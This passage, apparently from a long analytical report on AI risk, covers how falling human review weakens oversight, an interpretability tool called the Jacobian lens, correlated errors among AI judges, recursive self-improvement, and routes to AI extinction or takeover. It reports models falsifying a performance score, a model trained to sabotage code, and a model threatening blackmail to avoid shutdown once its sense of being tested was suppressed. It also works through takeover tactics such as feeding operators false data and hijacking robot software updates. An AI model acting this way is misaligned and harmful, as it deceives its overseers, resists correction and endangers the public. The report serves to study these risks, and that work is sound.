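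Now suppose reviewers become so busy that they catch only a fifth of the flaws, and 8% of changes enter the product with a flaw. If the rest of the staff are busy too, and notice only a quarter of those, the revert rate is again 2%, but 6% of changes now have hidden flaws, twice as many as before. The revert rate would also be 2% if AI had cut the share of flawed changes to 6.25% and staff still noticed two-fifths of the flaws that got past review, but then 3% of changes would have hidden flaws, the same as at the start. Someone who saw only the revert rate could not tell these cases apart.

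He and colleagues note that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once review has become more lenient or automatic. They therefore also examined what happened after an AI-written change was merged, and found that developers were hardly more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI-written changes were also no less likely than others to get a human review, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out problems that their measures miss, such as undetected defects or code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and gave its developers an unlimited budget for it.

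This conclusion seems right for accidental flaws, but the study provides little evidence about sabotage. Staff undo a change when it breaks something they care about. A deliberate weakness might break nothing until someone exploited it, so the revert rate would not rise before then.

The fall in human review is more relevant to catastrophe than the flat revert rate. The company wanted more code, and within ten months almost a third of its changes had no human reviewer, though nobody had deceived it or forced it to review less. A gradual handover of decisions might begin the same way. The AI tools didn't have to write better code than the staff for this to happen.

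### Reading a model's internal states

If people could read a model's internal computation, they might notice a bad intention before the model acted on it. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported progress towards this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a technique that lists words a model is in a position to say but may never write.

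A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the model's state at some layer, and h_final the list at the last layer, from which the model gets its next word. The researchers calculated how much a small change in h changes h_final, both at the same place in the text and at later places, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

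J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Multiplying h by J estimates how the current state will tend to affect the model's output. The model's final step then turns that estimate into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the researchers read the words with the highest scores. The averaging separates what a model is generally disposed to output from what it is producing in one particular text.

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), for example, researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answered "8" without mentioning a spider, but "spider" appeared among the words in the lens. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". The pattern was therefore part of the reasoning that produced the answer.

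The lens also revealed misbehaviour. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, the model wrote false figures into the file that contained the score, and the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it did so. In another test, the researchers examined a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code. Words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the lens even when the request was ordinary and the model's output looked unremarkable.

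These results are impressive, and Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team studying the internal workings of language models, reproduced some of them on another model. But in the sabotage test, the researchers already knew that something was wrong, and it is harder to search a model for a problem that nobody has described.

The lens also covers only part of what a model does. According to Anthropic, the patterns it finds account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these patterns, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French but continued it in fluent Spanish. Well-practised skills seem to bypass the patterns, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad habit might do the same. The lens also works poorly for ideas that have no single-word name, and some of its word lists make no sense. The researchers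 therefore do not claim that the lens alone is enough to monitor a model for misalignment.

Changes in the models may also offset progress in reading them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that several AI safety experts feared a trend towards models whose reasoning steps would be completely opaque to people.

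### Opaque institutions

Governments control banks by inspecting their accounts, questioning their staff and making them pay for harm they cause. They can do this even though nobody can read a bank manager's brain and a large bank is opaque to its own directors. People might control AI in the same way without understanding its internal computation.

AI is easier to inspect than a bank in some respects, because investigators can run tests on a model that a regulator can't run on a board of directors. They can put a model in the same situation a thousand times and keep a complete record of what it does. They can also change one of its internal patterns and see what happens, as Anthropic's researchers did with the spider.

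But audits and liability depend on facts that outsiders can establish. *What Info Is Verifiable?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that people can insure against rain but not against discouragement, because a court can find out whether it rained. A court could probably establish that an AI system had shut down a power station, but it would find it much harder to establish that a system which had done nothing wrong would attack if it got the chance.

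Liability also deters only those who have enough to lose. A company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, whether it causes $20 billion of harm or $1 trillion, and nobody could sue it if it caused human extinction.

Audits and lawsuits also improve through failure. The auditors of the energy company Enron approved its accounts for years before it collapsed in 2001, and the US government tightened the rules afterwards. Investors lost a great deal of money, but the country could learn from the mistake, which people can't do after a permanent catastrophe.

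*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines AI through the law and economics of agency, which deal with people who act on behalf of others, such as lawyers and company directors. Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work for AI agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make such agents visible and hold somebody liable for them. An earlier article in *Science*, *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), criticized existing governance initiatives for barely addressing autonomous systems.

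The comparison with banks shows that people can sometimes control what they can't read. Audits and liability should work reasonably well for harms that are visible, repairable and small enough for a company to pay for, but catastrophes have none of these features.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

If AI produces more work than people can read, AI might also review it. The software company that He and colleagues studied had AI review more than four-fifths of its pull requests. An AI reviewer that catches only half of all flaws is still much better than no reviewer.

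AI review doesn't remove all of the work that a greater volume of code creates. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, and 89% of respondents said they check whether the AI's comments on a pull request are valid. Interviews suggested that developers turn to AI review because they already have too much to read.

A company could use several AI reviewers and trust them when they agree. But different models, like copies of one model, tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this by asking AI judges which of two answers to a question was better. They measured the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges, and calculated how many independent judges would provide as much evidence:

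n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

For ten judges built on small, openly available models, ρ was about 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

More capable judges made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three together equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. When one of them is wrong, each of the others has about a 60% chance of being wrong too, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent.

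Taking a majority vote among the three judges therefore helped very little: it was right 93.3% of the time, while the judges averaged about 92% individually. Three independent judges of that quality would have reached about 98%. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by adding five weaker models to six strong ones, but the majority of this larger group was right slightly less often than the majority of the three best.

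Other studies also found that AI judges make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best single judge outperformed the whole panel, because the others repeated each other's errors and outvoted it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the two kinds made correlated errors.

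These experiments measured ordinary mistakes in marking answers, and their results may not apply to every kind of checking. A program that runs a fixed set of tests or verifies a formal proof doesn't share a language model's blind spots. Human reviewers can also share blind spots with each other, especially if they had the same teachers. But the results show that a company can't make its oversight reliable simply by buying more AI reviewers, even from competing suppliers.

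AI checkers are therefore most useful when people could recognise problems themselves but have too much output to review. They are less useful when the output is too hard for people to judge, because people then have no independent way to tell whether the checker is right.

### Ignorance and danger

Even a complete failure of oversight would not show that an AI system is dangerous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it works. A system might intend nothing bad even if people can't see what it intends.

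This objection is correct, so the argument from inscrutability still needs the premise that AI systems have aims people did not intend. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system is misaligned. Being unable to inspect it leaves the chance at 5%. If people had an inspection method that detected 80% of misaligned systems and never flagged an aligned one, a system that passed would have only about a 1% chance of being misaligned. Opacity does harm by preventing that reduction. If the chance of misalignment were one in a million to begin with, people would lose very little by being unable to inspect the system.

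A system can also become harder to read while becoming better behaved. OpenAI reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop may well reflect a real improvement, but it is weaker evidence of one if the model is also harder to monitor, much as a steady rate of reverted code changes is weaker evidence once people read less of the code.

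The comparison with aspirin is also flawed because an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Doctors didn't need to know how aspirin worked because they could observe what it did, and a pill has the same effect whether or not anyone is studying it. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented office where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model never blackmailed the executive, but before it had written anything, the Jacobian lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the patterns associated with being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

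Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on its awareness of the test. This is not proof, because suppressing internal patterns might also have disturbed the model in other ways, but it is a good reason to trust an opaque AI system's test results less than an opaque medicine's.

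## How numbers and speed could produce abilities beyond human reach

A large population of human-level systems could do AI research as well as commit fraud or break into networks. If they did this research well enough, they might build systems far better than any person at the skills that bring power. The two versions of the argument would then be stages of a single argument, in which numbers and speed lead to superhuman abilities.

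The process is a loop:

1. Copies of a human-level system work as AI researchers.
2. They find better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computing.
3. The company that owns them spends the saving on running more copies or on training a more capable model.
4. The larger or abler workforce goes back to research.

People already improve algorithms quickly without much help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years.

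If the company always chose to buy more copies in the third step, it would end up with an enormous number of human-quality minds, which would strengthen only the scale argument. The loop supports the ability argument only if better methods also produce better minds. Bostrom's claim about indirect reach implies that they eventually would, but leaves open how long this would take.

### When the loop sustains itself

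I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also treats the key issue as how much a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

Suppose a company has a fixed supply of chips, AI does all of its research, and each doubling of efficiency lets it run twice as many copies. The first doubling takes 12 months. What happens next depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before:

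| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months |
| 2 times as much | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 3 times as much | 12, 18, 27 and 40.5 months |

Progress accelerates by itself only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research. In the bottom row, research never stops, but it slows unless people add chips or researchers.

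Taken literally, the top row implies infinitely many doublings within 48 months, since 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth of this kind requires the time for one trip round the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. It cannot shrink that far if training a new model always takes at least three months. But each generation could still bring a bigger gain than the last, so progress could be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. Ord's result therefore gives little reassurance to people who have to respond within months.

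### From hundreds of researchers to tens of millions

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, estimated the loop's speed in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a 2023 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. He was responding to Alexander, who was optimistic because each GPT model had improved on the last by a fairly predictable amount. Davidson agreed that progress would be continuous but expected it to become very fast.

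He started from an estimate that GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If training lasted four months, OpenAI's chips performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. GPT-4 needed about 10¹² operations to process a token, so the same chips could process 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 simultaneous tasks at ten tokens a second each.

Davidson assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data as the last. Each would therefore take 100 times as much computing to train but only ten times as much to run, so the number of simultaneous tasks would grow tenfold. On these assumptions, GPT-6 could work on about 30 million tasks at once.

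Davidson imagined that GPT-6 was as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher, with each token worth a tenth of a second of human thought. OpenAI's research workforce would grow from hundreds of experts to tens of millions, or about 100,000-fold. His best guess was that AI could improve enough to overthrow humanity easily less than a year after reaching this level. He added that companies could choose not to use AI in this way.

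OpenAI has since released a GPT-6 that has not replaced the company's researchers, but this does not refute Davidson's prediction. The GPT-6 in his example would have taken about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP to train, about 600 times as much as the largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025. His prediction also begins only when AI can do the whole job of an expert researcher.

Davidson's estimate of the workforce's size is easier to criticise. His calculation gives the copies a whole training run's worth of chips just for thinking, but they would also need chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Copies working on the same problems would also get in each other's way. If Ord's earlier estimates for teams of agents applied here, a 100,000-fold increase in workers would give only about 300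 to 3,000 times as much output, which is still a huge increase.

Dean Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

In September 2026, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* revived the case for much larger numbers. Its 22 authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to the summary on GovAI's page for the paper, thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions.

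董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report, gives some of the paper's figures. The paper cites central estimates that doubling research effort yields 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of algorithmic progress. Each doubling would then need about 1.4 to 1.8 times the work of the one before, which is close to the top row of the table. If AI did all the research and these returns continued, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

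Both conditions are doubtful. The estimates come from historical data on three areas of AI research, and returns might fall as the easy discoveries run out. The researchers themselves accept that hardware limits, work that resists automation and diminishing returns could stop an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report.

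### Whether today's feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask a more modest question, which is whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. In their model, progress accelerates without outside help if

a × b × c > 1,

where a is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, b is the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more capable AI, and c is the percentage gain in capability from 1% more efficient algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and treat it as growing exponentially with the score.

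They put a at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put c at about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, b must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. They conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger.

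Going by the table, doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points, which would make researchers about 1.5 times as productive. But the next doubling needs twice as much work, so even with that gain it would take about a third longer if the company added nothing else.

This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain figures. If the returns to research are 1.9, the 22 researchers' highest estimate, instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 8% a point, just below the current 9%. If they are 1.2, the lowest estimate, the threshold is about 13%. So a reader who accepts both papers' figures cannot be confident which side of the threshold AI companies are on. In a note for METR (2026), two of Cunningham's team call their calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

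### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far AI had automated the company's research. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

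In August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, called AL4, AI does most of a task from general instructions and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI, and none was fully autonomous.

The rise is striking, but the percentage measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the research goes. If the 26% had taken no time and everything else had stayed the same, Anthropic's research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast. Real gains could be larger because AI also helps with most of the remaining work. Claude graded its own contribution, so an error in its judgment could affect every category. The result is still some evidence, but an outside measurement would be better.

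### Evidence that progress has sped up

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to unreleased models and data on training, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the assessment's main finding, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

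On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Anthropic's estimates had been lower. The document it published with Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation would put full automation less than a year away. He quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic already seems to have crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for a "dramatic acceleration". But extrapolating from a single year is risky, especially when the range for that year is so wide.

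There are several reasons to discount the figure. The index mostly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the earlier rate of progress may have been unusually low. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choices made in the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

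Another possible explanation is that a new kind of model improved faster than the old kind. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their scores rose about two to three times as fast as those of other models. This may well explain much of the earlier acceleration, but it explains a change that began in October 2025 less convincingly, because companies were already selling reasoning models before then.

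Even if progress has doubled in speed, the loop may not sustain itself. Companies are still adding chips and researchers, and a loop too weak to run without those additions can still speed up everyone's work. To show that the loop had passed the threshold, researchers would need evidence that each gain in capability was making the next one come sooner even with a fixed supply of chips and staff.

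Reports from individual researchers do not show how much AI speeds up research as a whole. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because they came from informal polls and because one person's output is not the company's. Kwa (2026) estimated from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his METR colleagues disagree. If both kinds of report were right, much of the extra individual output would not be speeding up the research as a whole.

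### What could stall the loop

Experiments are one likely obstacle. A million AI researchers could propose a million ways to train a model, but testing which ones work takes chips. The loop could also run short of good data or of the human judgement needed to choose among promising ideas.

Fast early progress by AI research agents may not last, because they may solve the easy problems and leave the hard ones unsolved. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot may quickly clear the low branches and leave the high ones untouched, so a farmer who measured only the first hour would greatly overestimate the harvest.

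METR tested agents on a task where people had already found most of the easy improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, most of it on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version of the program and a budget of up to $10,000, and the models made only small contributions. The record they started from was set in March 2026, so newer models might do better.

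Some improvements also have a limit. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that software using a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. If AI speeds up only such work, the loop may speed up progress only temporarily. METR found no evidence that Anthropic would face a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and says it is not confident.

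### Human review as a bottleneck

Human oversight may limit the loop. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much of Anthropic's code that human review has become the constraint. A company that wanted faster progress would therefore have a reason to review less.

Anthropic already relies mostly on machines to watch its agents. According to 凤凰网, an automatic monitor looked at more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them, or more than 20,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. Most of the other flags may be false alarms, but people would have to trust the monitors to know that.

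Weak oversight does more damage in AI research than in most other work, because a misaligned AI doing the research could influence the aims of the next model, whereas a saboteur in a software company can hide a flaw in a product. If nobody noticed, the next model would be both more capable and misaligned, and it might then help to train its own successor. The weak oversight in the scale argument would thus lead to the misaligned aims that the argument from superhuman abilities depends on.

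The 22 researchers want governments to place auditors inside leading companies and to require reports on how much research AI does. They also suggest limiting how fast AI's capabilities grow, which would keep the loop slow enough for people to review what it produces. Companies and countries would have to trust each other to obey the limit.

### Better at research, or better at everything

A self-sustaining loop might make AI better only at some tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop requires only narrow capabilities. An AI system could become superhuman at speeding up code and still be no better at running a hospital, because faster code doesn't supply the missing patient data.

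They think the boundary is probably between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are not. A narrow loop might therefore also improve AI at mathematics and most kinds of programming. It could produce very good hackers, but it would help much less with designing a virus or predicting how a government would react.

The loop could then support the ability argument for cyberattacks without supporting it for biological weapons. Defenders of the argument can reply that a system superhuman at AI research could work out how to learn harder skills from less data. That is possible, and people learn such skills from far less data than AI systems use. But it is a further claim about what research can achieve, and rising scores on easily checked tests are little evidence for it.

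### If the loop stalls

If the loop works broadly, scale leads to superhuman abilities, and people may have very little time between the two. If it stalls at about the human level, the scale argument has to work without superhuman abilities, as Karnofsky meant his version to do.

Other people worry about systems that never become superintelligent because governments and companies can use them against people. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that AI can already threaten democracy through mass surveillance, manipulation and automated warfare. These dangers don't require misaligned systems or a research loop, but they would not amount to the takeover Karnofsky describes.

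A loop that stalls can still strengthen the scale argument. If the loop doubles efficiency ten times before researchers run out of ideas, and the company uses all the savings to run more copies, it will have about 1,000 times as many copies, none cleverer than the first. Showing that the loop will stall therefore rules out one route to superhuman abilities, but people may still face a much larger population of human-level systems.

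Controlling human-level AI systems that work quickly and in large numbers would also give people some protection against superintelligence. If people could reliably see and stop what these systems do, they could also see and stop the systems' research, and so decide whether to let them keep developing more capable AI. But human researchers might still build a superintelligence slowly by themselves, and a company in control of its systems might choose to let that research continue anyway.

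## What extinction, takeover and gradual loss of control each require

Whether AI research can speed itself up matters more for some catastrophes than for others. An AI system that needed a weapon nobody has invented might depend on this speed-up, but a society could slowly hand its decisions to human-level systems without it. Working backwards from each outcome helps show what it requires.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe five steps needed for a chain of events to end in permanent loss: AI causes dangerous effects in the world, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and people fail to recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the others, so an AI breaking into a power company would be evidence only of how such a chain might begin. People could also permanently lose their influence without any disaster, so the chain doesn't fit every outcome.

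### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025, the US research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove this.

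The study covers only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and it excludes any disaster that leaves survivors. It examines how an AI might exploit three threats often called existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

The team doesn't think an AI could cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all usable farmland, and burning the most fuel-rich places would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Greater intelligence would hardly help, because better planning doesn't create more warheads or fuel.

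According to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), RAND researchers concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards. They warned that this could change if governments make AI part of the chain of decisions, or if AI gains unauthorised access.

Vermeer's team thought a pandemic was a plausible way to cause extinction, but even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves. If one person in a million avoided exposure, about 8,300 people would survive, however deadly the disease was.

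Making such a disease would also be hard. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, compares it to building with Lego without instructions. He says that everything collapses if one piece is out of place, and that if this were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies in the same article that a much smarter AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. An AI might get people to run the experiments this way, but the experiments could still fail.

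The third threat, global warming, would not cause extinction in its ordinary form, because some people could move to places that remained habitable, even if only near the poles. But industry can already make greenhouse gases that are much more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people make in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live.

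An AI would have to hide this from international monitoring, which past experience suggests would be difficult. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. A few hundred million tonnes spread over a century would be more than 100 times that amount each year. However, the scientists took several years to notice the increase, and a gas that lasts for centuries remains a problem after production stops.

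### The four things an extinction plan needs

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

1. the aim of causing extinction;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
4. the ability to keep going without people, because it would have to take further action against survivors after society had begun to collapse.

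Nothing on this list is obviously beyond human reach. People run missile launchers and chemical plants, and some have kept large conspiracies secret for years. The last condition is the most unusual, because every human army has relied on farmers and engineers who survived the war. An AI would need machines to do their work, so even a highly intelligent system might have to wait until there were enough robots.

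The first condition is harder to defend. People wiped out the dodo without intending to. Sailors hunted the birds, and the animals they brought ashore ate the eggs. An AI that controlled most of the world's industry might likewise make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That is convincing for a secret pandemic, which takes deliberate planning, but much less convincing for a change in the atmosphere once an AI no longer needs people's permission.

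Vermeer told *Nature* in September 2026 that some predictions of doom start from so many untestable assumptions that the debate risks resembling one about faith, according to a summary by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, similarly argues in the Scripps News article that people should be able to prove or disprove such claims.

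RAND has a point that predictions are hard to test when they name no mechanism. But its own hypothesis is hard to test too, since no description of a future event could show "conclusively" that AI threatens extinction. RAND's more useful result is that it could not rule out two of the routes to extinction it examined. This doesn't show how likely extinction is, but it suggests what governments should watch, such as chemical plants and disease outbreaks.

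### If control comes before extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that those who seize power rarely begin by killing everyone. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

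The reply changes what an AI would need. Once in control, it wouldn't have to hide its chemical plants, because nobody could order it to close them. It could also make people build the robots that would eventually replace them. The total risk is then

P(extinction) = P(direct attack succeeds) + P(takeover) × P(extinction after takeover),

where the two terms cover separate cases. If a direct attack had a 0.1% chance of success, a takeover had a 5% chance, and 40% of takeovers ended in extinction, the total would be 2.1%. These figures are invented, but they show how a direct attack could be extremely unlikely while extinction remained 20 times more likely. RAND's study mainly concerns the smaller term.

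The bombing of Rotterdam makes an AI takeover look easier than it would be. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and threatening to bomb another city. Counting only the bombing's victims leaves out the hundreds of thousands of soldiers Germany needed to make its threat credible, and an AI would need some equivalent force. The example is more alarming in another respect. The occupation ended only because foreign armies defeated Germany, and after a worldwide takeover there would be nobody outside to help.

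In a comment below the reply, one defender argues that an AI in control would be in no hurry and might have billions of years to carry out its plans. That assumes its control would be extremely secure. If people had a 1% chance each year of regaining control, an AI that waited a century would have only about a 37% chance of still being in power. A cautious AI might therefore act sooner, or spend the time making rebellion impossible. Either way, it would no longer have to finish before people could notice and stop it, which is what makes the direct attacks RAND considers so difficult.

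### Takeover with new weapons or ordinary ones

A takeover is a narrower event than a loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. An AI that crashed a power grid and then stopped working would fit this definition without having taken over anything. To take over, AI systems have to defeat or paralyse everyone who could stop them, stay in control afterwards, and keep their own electricity running.

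A new weapon, such as the self-copying machines in Yudkowsky's example, would make the first of these tasks much easier, but inventing it may require abilities people lack.

Ordinary weapons avoid this difficulty because drones, computer viruses, propaganda and bribes already exist, and people know how to use them. An AI relying on these would still have to gather enough of them and use them together.

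Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant in Natanz while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Human programmers wrote it, so it required no superhuman abilities. An AI that had broken into enough factories and military bases might also hide its preparations by feeding operators false data. But Stuxnet only delayed Iran's programme. The Iranians replaced the damaged machines, and their government never lost control of the plant or the country.

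Small forces have also conquered large states. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Cortés was not much cleverer than his opponents. He had steel, guns and horses, but he also had many thousands of Indigenous allies who resented Aztec rule, and smallpox killed much of the population he was fighting. An AI might similarly win by joining one human faction against another. The comparison gives only limited support to the claim that an AI could take over with ordinary weapons, because guns and horses were new to the Aztecs and nobody planned the smallpox.

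People who think drones and computer viruses would be enough often imagine them directed by a strategist far better than any human general. That version of the argument still depends on superhuman ability, even though the weapons are ordinary. Karnofsky's version requires a very large number of AI systems, but no new weapons or superhuman strategist.

### What a coup needs

Military coups are a better test of what ordinary planners can achieve, because small groups have attempted them many times. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Presumably very few of the plotters were geniuses, but many were officers who already commanded soldiers. Their position mattered more than their intelligence, which suggests an AI with authority over an army's communications could be more dangerous than a more intelligent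 AI without it.

Taking over the world is much harder than taking over a country. An AI that had to take over all nine nuclear-armed states, with an independent one-in-two chance in each, would succeed about once in 500 attempts. The chances would not be independent if the same AI model, or models with the same fault, worked for several of these governments. Taking over only a few of these states might also be enough, if the AI could then frighten the others into submission.

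People plotting a coup have to persuade soldiers to follow them, but an AI might be able to command machines directly. RAND warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. If people had already bought the robots for factories and homes, the AI would not have to build an army in secret, though it would still need to compromise the updates. If there were ten manufacturers and the AI had a 50% chance of breaking into each, it could expect to control about half of the robots and would have to fight the rest. It would control all of them only about once in 1,000 attempts. This protection would disappear if a single company supplied the update software to all ten manufacturers.

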